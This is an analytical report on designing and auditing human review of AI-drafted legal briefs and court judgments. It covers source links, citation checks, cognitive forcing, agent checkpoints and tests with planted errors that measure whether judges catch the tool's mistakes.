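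Vendors' marketing has made such misunderstandings more likely. Charlotin compared legal AI companies' past and current promises about hallucinations. Most of the main vendors had overclaimed and then backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

Sanctions on lawyers could improve the tools indirectly, because lawyers who fear a fine should prefer software that makes checking easy. A large firm can test several products and insist on a contract that requires source links. A solo lawyer has less bargaining power and, like State Farm's lawyer, may not discover what her tool fails to check until after filing.

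## Which design features help a lawyer or judge review well?

Fear of a fine gives a lawyer a reason to check a draft, but it doesn't help him find mistakes. Software can help if it makes checking an answer take much less effort than working it out again.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a person's decisions only so far as it lets them verify the AI's answer. In their example, if an AI says only that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze or trust the answer. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments, most of them with explanations that showed which features had influenced the AI's prediction. Only five involved explanations that let people verify the answer, and those five were the only ones in which explanations clearly helped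 people and AI do better together than either did alone. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results had come out, so this pattern may partly reflect how they sorted them.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea on actual mazes, in five experiments with 731 people. In small and medium mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers about as often whether or not they saw its route. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the route. They also accepted fewer when the route was shown as a highlighted line rather than a list of directions ("left, up, right"). Paying people more for correct answers also reduced how often they accepted wrong ones.

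In legal work, a link to a 60-page judgment is like the list of directions. It provides the evidence, but checking it takes almost as long as doing the research, so a judge in a hurry will probably trust the draft. A highlighted paragraph is more like the drawn line because it is quicker to check. However, deciding whether the paragraph supports a legal claim takes training, while anyone can see a line cross a wall.

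*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises that programmers reviewing an AI agent's code should have tests and other evidence beside each claim, because a written rationale may help them find a doubtful claim but doesn't test it. Software can test few parts of a judgment this way, but it can check dates and sums. Suppose the limitation period in the flooring case is two years. The tool could print the calculation beside the finding: floor delivered 21 March 2024, claim filed 10 March 2026, eleven days to spare. Seeing such a thin margin gives a judge good reason to look up the delivery date.

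### Links to the supporting passage

The best experiment on source links is in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In it, 308 American adults saw difficult factual questions with answers from a fictitious language model. Some answers came with an explanation, some with clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The table gives the share of people who agreed with the model.

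| Answer came with | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The study used questions selected because most people get them wrong, which is probably why the false answers were so convincing. Sources alone made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Adding an explanation removed most of the protection against wrong answers. This is a problem for draft judgments, which consist largely of explanation.

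Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link. When the model was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though those who clicked may simply have been more careful. Some participants also wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. A drafting tool should therefore display the source passage beside the sentence it supports, so that reviewers can see the evidence without clicking.

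A link can also lead to a source that doesn't support the claim. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten language models with web search and found that 30.6% were unfaithful to the source, with rates from 12.3% to 44.9% depending on the model. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that six commercial models gave at least one link in 84.7% to 98.3% of their answers, but how often a model cited sources poorly predicted its accuracy. Both studies concern the open web, where sources are worse than in a legal database.

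A highlighted paragraph in a legal text may contain the losing side's argument or a dissenting judge's opinion, which can look like perfect support out of context. The display should show the surrounding paragraphs and identify whose view each paragraph gives.

No experiment has isolated the effect of links in legal work. The law students who used Vincent AI left fewer hallucinations in their work than those who used o1-preview, but the tools differed in much more than their links.

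### Checks that a case exists and is still good law

Looking up a citation is the easiest part of review to automate. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) considers citation checking a well-defined task for which lawyers already have adequate software, such as Westlaw Edge's Quickcheck. He works for a New York appeal court and analysed the rules and guidance on AI in that state's courts.

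When software finds no match for a citation, it can report the failure or suggest the case that the writer probably meant. *CiteAnchor* (2026) tested both abilities in a general citation checker. A language model with ordinary web search proposed a source for 85.3% of the faulty citations that had a recoverable source. But it recognised only 31.0% of the citations for which no source could be found, and presumably suggested something for many of the others. The CiteAnchor system proposed a source for only 65.9% of the first group but recognised 92.4% of the second. A checker like CiteAnchor is much safer for a court. An invented case is the easiest error to find, but if software replaces it with a real, irrelevant one, somebody has to read a judgment to notice the error.

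AI systems also cite real but wrong sources in medicine. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical research questions, reports that an AI judge found the wrong source in 13.0% of citations to publications and 20.3% of citations to registered trials. Answers that were otherwise well grounded were about as likely to contain such a citation as other answers. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a draft's general quality whether its citations need reading.

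The check for later treatment can also fail. Lexis+ AI, for example, cited a decision as authority for the very rule it had abolished. A drafting tool should therefore report each check separately: whether the case exists, whether its name matches its number, how later courts have treated it, and whether anyone has confirmed that the passage supports the sentence. A single green tick for all four would be worse than no tick, because the reviewer would probably assume it covered the last check, which software performs least reliably. The tool should also mark any check that hasn't been done as "not checked".

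Current products offer some of these features. Legal research tools link citations to documents, and JudgeGPT puts retrieved passages in footnotes. It is harder to learn where a product is likely to fail. Williams notes that vendors do not identify the uses that call for caution in their documentation. Reviewers may not learn this from an institution's approval either. When New York's court administration approves an AI tool, it vouches for the tool's technical safety but not for its suitability for any particular task.

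### Marked uncertainty and contrary authority

A tool can mark the parts of a draft most likely to be wrong, most simply with a confidence score, but the evidence for such scores is discouraging. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, made suggestions and explained them. In one version, it also displayed its confidence when it was unsure. People who saw this score did not perform significantly better or worse than those who saw only the explanation.

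A language model's stated confidence may also have little to do with its accuracy, which researchers call miscalibration. Marking low-confidence sentences in yellow can then do harm, because a reviewer who checks those sentences will be inclined to skip the rest.

Marking contradictions helps a reviewer more than showing a confidence score. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the false explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with 69.7% of the contradictory answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones. The drafting tool could flag contradictions in the file, such as an invoice and an email that give different delivery dates. A judge can check that warning in a minute, whereas a confidence score of 82% doesn't tell her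 what to check.

Showing contrary authority would help the reviewer check the law, much as showing conflicting documents helps with the facts. If the draft favours the customer, the tool would show the best decisions for the builder next to it. This is the only feature here aimed directly at omitted authority. Another reason to include it is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. *Man and machine* lists experiments in which jurors and professional magistrates showed this bias.

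No experiment seems to have tested the effect of showing lawyers contrary authority. The feature could easily fail, because a search that missed the leading case once may miss it again. The tool should therefore run a separate search using the builder's arguments rather than the draft's. Even then, an empty panel could mean that no contrary case exists or that the search was poor, so the display should show which courts and years the search covered.

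### Asking for the reviewer's own view first

Buçinca and colleagues mainly studied *cognitive forcing*, meaning designs that interrupt a quick judgment and push people to think. They tested three designs, each with a different group. One group had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer, another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third saw it only if they asked. The three designs worked about equally well, so the table combines their results for cases where people had to identify the ingredient and the AI was wrong.

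| Condition | Chose correctly | Followed the AI's error |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | n/a |
| AI with explanation | 8% | 64% |
| AI with cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy that people had lost by seeing a wrong suggestion. Across all the questions, however, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that accuracy on the questions it got right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. That drop may be due to chance, but Vasconcelos and colleagues also read the experiment as showing that forcing reduces reliance on correct suggestions.

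This matters more as models improve. If a tool is wrong 3% of the time, a gain of 19 points in accuracy where it is wrong adds about 0.6 points to overall accuracy, while a loss of 5 points where it is right would subtract nearly 5. These figures come from a food quiz, so courts should not base plans on them, but they suggest asking for the judge's own view only on the few questions that decide a case.

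When the AI was wrong, people also tended to perform worse with the designs they liked and trusted more. A court that chooses software by asking its judges which version they like could therefore end up with the one that protects them least from the AI's errors.

In the simulated criminal court, the closest evidence to judicial work, Agudo and colleagues found that wrong ratings affected people's judgment, particularly when they saw the rating before judging for themselves. That supports asking for the judge's view before showing her the draft, though almost all the participants were laypeople. The software should also keep her first view on screen once the draft appears. If she writes "claim too late, floor delivered 3 March" and the draft orders the builder to pay, she should see the two side by side.

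A tool can also leave the drafting to the judge. The European Commission's example of an exempt tool works this way, checking a finished judgment against the file. The judge can't anchor on the tool's draft because she never sees one, but she still has to do the writing, which is the work courts most want to reduce.

### Reasons and second reviewers

Many approval screens ask for a reason only when someone rejects the output. Rejecting then means writing a paragraph, while accepting takes one click, so a tired reviewer has a small incentive to accept. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, asking for a reason in both cases should remove some of that incentive. Experiments on lawyers or judges don't seem to have tested this prediction.

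A judge who has to justify every acceptance of the AI's output will probably soon use a stock sentence such as "I have reviewed the file and agree", or have a chatbot write the justification. A specific question, such as which document proves the delivery date, is harder to evade because she has to open the file to answer it. A wrong answer also lets a later reader see where her review failed.

The research on complacency found that teams show automation bias too, so a second reviewer can be a weaker safeguard than it seems. In *Mata*, the second lawyer read the filing for style because he trusted the first. A second reviewer is more useful if she gets the file without the first reviewer's conclusion and looks for different problems from the first.

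The earlier example of 30 wrong citations shows why. The reviewer found all 15 invented cases but only a fifth of the 15 misstated holdings, or 60% of the errors overall. Two such reviewers working independently would find all 15 invented cases and, on average, 5.4 of the misstated holdings, or 68% of the total. That is below the 84% (1 − 0.4²) they would find if every error were equally easy to spot, because the second reviewer mostly repeats the easy work of finding invented cases. A court would gain more by leaving the invented cases to software and having the second person read only the decisive passages. In most legal systems that person could only advise, since the decision belongs to the judge assigned to the case.

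### Reviewing the work of an agent

Suppose the builder's lawyer has an agent write the whole defence. The agent classifies the contract as a sale of goods, although it was mainly for building work, and then searches only for sales cases. The finished brief cites twenty decisions, all of which exist, remain good law and support the sentences they are attached to. The lawyer can check every citation and still file a brief based on the wrong body of law, because the agent's choice to treat the contract as a sale does not appear in the brief.

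Small risks also add up across an agent's steps, as they do across the claims in a long answer. If an agent prepares each brief in five independent steps, and each step is right 98% of the time, at least one step will be wrong in about 10% of briefs.

| Safeguard | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The agent waits for approval before it continues | With too many, the lawyer clicks through them |
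| Step record | The software keeps each step's inputs, choices and results | Few people read a long record unless they already suspect something |
| Reversible action | The lawyer can undo a step and rerun the later ones | It doesn't help with an error nobody notices, or after filing |

Of the three, only checkpoints can stop an error before other work depends on it, so they belong after the decisions that shape the rest of the work, which here are the facts and the type of contract. The agent should also stop before any step that a person can't undo, such as filing the brief or writing to the other side. Between checkpoints, it can work without interruption as long as each step is reversible.

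It is less certain that people review an agent's early choices well when they see them. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people in Britain and the United States to review an AI's plan and the resulting draft in five writing tasks. In three of the tasks, the plan contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

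People who examined assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who considered changes, but not significantly less often than the control group. After adjustment for differences between tasks and participants, examining assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than having no prompt (odds ratio 0.45). Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumption questions, but a court has little reason to adopt them yet based on these results. In separate interviews with 12 people, only four read the plan before the draft, which suggests that displaying the steps is not enough to make people review them.

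### From case file to signed decision

The small-claims tool can combine these features. Suppose the builder delivered the floor on 3 March 2024, as the invoice shows, so the customer's claim of 10 March 2026 came a week too late. The tool has instead taken 21 March as the delivery date, from an email about a later delivery of skirting boards.

| Step | The judge sees | She must | She can undo | The log records |
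|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. File | Claim, defence and evidence, but no draft | Note who should win and what the case turns on | Her note, at any time | Her note and the documents she opened |
| 2. Facts | Each extracted fact beside its source, with conflicts marked | Settle the conflicts that affect the result | Any fact; later steps then rerun | The tool's version, hers and the source |
| 3. Law | Rules and cases with their passages, the status of each check, and the best authority for each side | Read the decisive passages and accept or reject them | Any choice of authority | The searches, the checks and her choices |
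| 4. Draft | A judgment built on steps 2 and 3, beside her first note | Edit it and give a reason for keeping or changing the result | Any passage, or the whole draft | Each version and her reason |
| 5. Signature | The final text and any open questions | Resolve them and sign | Her signature, until the court sends the judgment | The signed text and its differences from the draft |
| 6. Dispatch | Confirmation of what the court sent | Nothing further | Only slips, where the law allows | The version sent and the time |

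She now has two chances to catch the wrong date before she signs. In step 1 she may notice that the builder calls the claim late and write that the case depends on the delivery date. In step 2 the tool shows the invoice and the email together, and she can't continue until she has chosen between them. Once she picks 3 March, the limitation calculation changes and the tool drafts a judgment for the builder. If she notices the error only after signing, she can still withdraw the judgment before it leaves the court.

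The judge can also stop using the tool at any step and write the judgment herself. AESIA suggests a continuity plan so that cases can go on if the court switches the tool off for everyone.

Another version uses the same model and the same file but has only an "approve" button. The judge sees four well-written pages that order the builder to pay €1,800. According to the draft, the builder delivered the floor on 21 March 2024 and the claim is in time. Every case it cites is real. The screen doesn't show that another document gives a different date. To reject the draft, she has to open the file in another program and start from a blank page. After she approves, the court sends the judgment at once, and the log contains her name and the time. On appeal, nobody can tell from that entry whether she considered the invoice.

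The first version takes more time. If steps 1 to 5 take 20 minutes, a judge can finish 24 files in an eight-hour day with no hearings or breaks, so a list of forty would not fit in a day. An undisputed claim would take much less time because it has no conflicts to settle and little law to read. But a court that buys the tool to clear its backlog will feel pressure to switch the steps off, and the provider has to decide whether to allow it. The case for locking a step is strongest for step 2, because a few minutes of work there protect all the later steps.

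The detailed log can also make judges less candid. Williams reports that New York's courts keep the prompts of judges and staff as institutional records, open to audit and disclosure. If a judge expects the losing party to read her first note, she may write something noncommittal, and the note will no longer protect her judgment from the draft's influence. A court could keep the notes from step 1 separately, under the rules that protect judges' deliberations, and leave the tool's proposals and the judge's final choices open to inspection.

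Nobody appears to have tested this combination of features with judges, and each could interfere with the others. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a design guide, warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with a system's actual users. In this tool, the most likely problem is that a judge who has worked through steps 2 and 3 will feel she has done her checking and read the draft in step 4 less closely than she would have without those steps.

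## How can a provider or a court show that review works?

Suppose the small-claims court adopts the tool with all its steps, and a year later a lawyers' association asks whether the judges catch the tool's errors. The court president can produce a policy requiring judges to check every draft, a log with an approval for every judgment, and a figure showing a 1% override rate, but none of these shows whether the judges catch errors.

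A court's review policy describes what judges are supposed to do, so a court with a good policy could still have what *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls "fictional human oversight", which is essentially review in name only. An approval log is hardly better evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, points out that if a record contains only "accept" or "reject", nobody can tell a reviewed item from a rubber-stamped one.

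The override rate is less informative than it looks, because three very different courts could report the same 1%. In this hypothetical table, each court's tool produces 1,000 drafts and the judges change the result in ten.

| Court | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts corrected | Correct drafts spoiled | Wrong judgments issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, careful judges | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor tool, inattentive judges | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
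| Accurate tool, mistaken judges | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. This comparison would expose the inattentive judges, who override 1% of drafts when 10% are wrong, but not the mistaken judges, whose override rate equals the tool's error rate. It also requires someone to measure the tool's error rate without relying on the judges' corrections.

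### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been trained and told about the tendency to overtrust AI, and that the system has a stop button. Researchers can also run an empirical test, in which overseers work with the system for a set time, and measure whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. A checklist is inexpensive and can establish that a feature or procedure exists, but only a test can show how people use it.

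A longer checklist has the same limit. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns each item of Article 14(4) into a series of questions. One is whether overseers can override outputs beyond predefined exceptional cases, which an auditor can check by trying to override one. Another is whether the interface is designed to reduce automation bias. A provider that displays a warning on the screen could answer yes, even if every judge ignores it.

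Auditors can still learn a lot by testing the system directly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests checking whether a rejection blocks every path the output could take, and whether a modified action needs renewed approval. In the court, an auditor could reject a test draft and look for copies in the dispatch queue, then edit a signed judgment and see whether the software asks for a new signature. These tests take minutes and could reveal that the software doesn't enforce the judge's decisions.

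Langer and colleagues acknowledge that empirical testing is difficult. It needs people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and often several studies. Results from one setting may not apply in another, and it is unclear whether a provider should test again after every software update or change of staff. Some requirements, most notably fairness, have no agreed right answer to test against, and others, such as awareness of bias, concern states of mind. But they warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a provider can always argue afterwards that it was the best one possible.

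They suggest adding a test where a checklist gives no clear result. For a tool that drafts judgments, a checklist will never clearly show whether judges notice errors, which is the main question, so a test should be the normal requirement. The lack of a right answer is also less of an obstacle here, since many of the tool's errors are plain mistakes of fact.

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, includes a clause called "Testing for automation bias". In DIN's contents list, this clause and the next both start on page 21, so it fills less than a page. That is enough space to require testing, but hardly enough to specify error types, numbers of cases and a pass mark, unless the clause refers to another document. A provider will probably have to design most of the test itself.

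### A test with planted errors

A good tool makes too few natural errors for a court to measure how well reviewers catch them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes planting known errors in otherwise verified cases, as software testers do with deliberate faults.

The provider of the small-claims tool could start by having it draft judgments for closed cases. Two experienced lawyers, working separately, would check every draft against the file and correct it. The provider would then plant one error in some of the drafts and leave the others correct, as controls. The errors should cover the kinds a judge will meet, such as an invented case, a misread delivery date or a missing leading decision. As Gan and Gan note, a test with planted errors measures only how well reviewers detect those kinds of error. A test full of invented cases would produce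 an excellent result but would not measure whether judges notice misstated holdings. Where possible, the provider should reuse errors the tool has made, because errors that people make up may be easier to spot.

The judges should work under normal conditions, with their usual software and number of files. If the court normally gives them four minutes per file, a test that gives them 40 doesn't measure how well they review files in the time they actually have.

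The test must measure both the detection rate and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct drafts that the reviewer identifies as wrong. A judge who rejects every draft has a detection rate of 100%, but her false-alarm rate, also 100%, shows that she can't tell good drafts from bad ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of how well people use AI at work, also requires both measurements.

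Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of how well a person distinguishes wrong drafts from correct ones:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. In an example from Gan and Gan, reviewers detect 50% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%, or 78.9% with a false-alarm rate of 20%. In both cases d′ is about 1.645, so the reviewers are equally good at distinguishing wrong drafts from correct ones, but they object more readily in the second case. If 30 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, the reviewers in the second case find about 24 of them instead of 15, but they also question 194 correct drafts instead of 49. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a second look takes and how often the judge then introduces an error into a correct draft.

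The test should also record the final judgment, because people can sense that the AI is wrong without reaching the right answer, as many did in the simulated criminal court described earlier. A judge who flags the flooring draft but changes the wrong date has not helped the builder.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assesses oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a missed limitation period should count for more than a missed page reference, and the provider should report separately on errors that change who wins. The paper's most demanding standard for effective oversight is that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. To test for that, the provider needs to compare judges who review the tool's drafts with judges who decide the same files without a draft, and with the tool's unreviewed drafts.

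The provider needs the unaided group to tell whether the tool has made judges' decisions worse, though this group is easy to leave out because it is expensive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make people more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions. A study of only the people who saw the score could not have shown this.

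Gan and Gan would also test people with an automated checker switched off. In the small-claims tool, the checker could be the feature that marks conflicting dates. If it fails unnoticed, only the judges themselves can catch the conflicts. In their simulation, an organisation with a very good checker detected 99.3% of errors while the checker worked but only 21.5% when it first failed, because the staff had stopped practising. With a weaker checker, the figures were 86.8% and 75.0%. These figures are simulated, not measured, but they are a good reason to repeat the test after judges have used the tool for a year or two.

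### How many errors does a test need?

Judges with a true detection rate of 95% would catch all of *n* independent planted errors with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 59 errors (4.8%). Judges with a lower rate would do so even less often, so a perfect score on 59 errors supports a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. To support a rate of at least 90%, 29 errors are enough, because 0.9²⁹ is about 4.7%. The required number rises quickly if the judges miss any.

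| Errors missed | Planted errors needed for "at least 90%" | Planted errors needed for "at least 95%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

The provider has to set the number of errors before the test. If it keeps adding errors until the result looks good, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

A perfect score is also hard to achieve. Even judges who catch 99% of errors would miss at least one of 59 about 45% of the time. Given how people perform in experiments, most courts will fall far below 95%, and an estimate of the share of errors their judges catch will be more useful to them than a pass mark. If judges catch 60 of 100 errors, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%, and a court can use that range to calculate how many errors remain after review.

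The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that the errors are independent, so that catching one doesn't change the chance of catching another. A judge who is careful with one file is probably careful with the next, and someone who knows a particular overruled case will spot it every time. Suppose six judges review ten errors each, and any two results from the same judge have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the 60 errors by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 32 independent errors. Catching all 60 would then support a catch rate of at least 90%, but not 95%. It is better to have many judges review a few errors each, with no more than one error per draft.

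If one draft in ten contains an error, a test with 59 errors requires 590 drafts, or about 197 hours of review at 20 minutes each, most of it spent on correct drafts. Thirty judges could share this in a little under seven hours each. With errors in half the drafts, the test would take only 39 hours, but judges who find a mistake in every second draft will soon start looking harder than they do at work, and the test will overstate how well they normally catch errors. Including more correct drafts also makes the estimate of the false-alarm rate more precise. Gan and Gan calculate that with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases, a d′ of 1.645 has a standard error of about 0.25, which falls to 0.16 with 400 correct cases.

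A provider can afford a test of this size more easily than a single court can, and it can spread the cost over all its customers. But the provider's result holds only for judges who are similar to those tested and have similar workloads. A court should at least run a smaller test under its own conditions, and the provider should repeat the large test when it replaces the underlying model.

### Monitoring review in daily use

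Judges usually know when they are being tested, which may change how they review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. A court therefore also needs evidence from judges' everyday work.

Logs are the easiest source of evidence, provided they record more than approval. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, users gave their own opinion that many organisations can show that an override happened, but far fewer can show what the reviewer saw or whether she could still intervene. Nobody can reconstruct this later if the software didn't record it at the time. In the flooring case, the log should show whether the judge had the invoice on her screen and whether the court could still hold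 back the judgment. It should also separate changes to the result, the facts and the authorities from changes of style, because otherwise a judge who only corrects punctuation can produce an override rate that suggests real review.

Even a detailed log records only activity, so the court should have a second judge check a random sample of signed judgments, working from the case file alone. If she finds no serious errors in 299 judgments, the court can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. But she will miss some errors too. If she detects only 60% of them, the court can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.7%.

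ICO's *Human review*, audit guidance from the British data protection regulator, recommends several of these measures for AI decisions in general. It advises organisations to log each override and the reason for it, document their sampling method and the error rate they will tolerate, and give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation supplies misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

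Appeals and reversals reveal some errors that everyone inside the court missed, but counting them is a poor way to measure how often errors occur. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that people may not object because they don't know the procedure or fear that it will harm them. An appeal court may also reverse a judgment for reasons unrelated to the tool. Reversals are more useful when examined individually. If a judgment is reversed because of a wrong date, the court can use the log to find out where the date came from and whether the judge ever saw the right one, then check other cases for the same fault.

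### Can a court test judges without harming anyone?

Planting errors in live cases would give the most realistic results but put parties at risk. If the court plants a false delivery date in the flooring draft and the judge misses it, the software has to stop the judgment before the court sends it. If that safeguard failed, the builder would have to pay €1,800 because of an experiment he never agreed to. Even if the safeguard worked, he could reasonably ask why the court gave the judge deciding his case a statement it knew was false.

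Airport security has used planted errors for years. Software adds images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real bags and immediately tells the screener whether the threat was fictional. This endangers nobody because the added weapons aren't real, but a false date planted in a draft judgment can end up in the final one.

A court can get much of the realism by putting closed cases, with the names changed, in the judges' ordinary queue. The judges know that the queue includes test cases but not which ones they are, and the registry marks them so that no judgment can be issued in them. No party's case depends on the result, although real parties wait slightly longer. If ten judges each get one test case a week for 45 weeks, and half of the drafts contain an error, the court will have about 225 drafts with an error and 225 correct ones in a year, which is plenty for assessing the court as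 a whole.

The other objection is that measuring judges threatens their independence. A justice ministry that knows each judge's detection rate could use it to decide promotions or to pressure judges whose rulings it dislikes. Whoever writes the test also decides what counts as an error, so judges might learn to follow the test writer's view of the law.

The court can limit both dangers. The judiciary, not the ministry or the software company, should run the test and hold the data. The test should include only errors with a checkable answer, such as a wrong date or a case cited for the opposite of what it held, and leave out questions on which judges may reasonably differ. The judiciary should publish results for the court as a whole and give each judge's results only to that judge.

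In the example, each judge sees only about 22 errors a year, so one who catches 11 of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* similarly concluded that judging an individual airport screener requires data from many planted images, drawn from a large and representative library, with allowance for how hard each image is. Few courts could meet those conditions, so ranking judges would be unfair as well as intimidating.

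These answers work less well in a court with three judges, where everyone can guess whose results lowered the average. Such courts could pool their results with others in the region. A judge's results might also stay very poor for years while nobody else is allowed to see them. The judiciary could offer training without penalties, but this would only help if the judge accepted it.

But leaving review unmeasured also puts judicial independence at risk. If judges adopt nearly everything the tool drafts and nobody finds out, a software company is shaping judgments without any of the safeguards that apply to judges. A pooled test that the judiciary runs itself seems much less intrusive.
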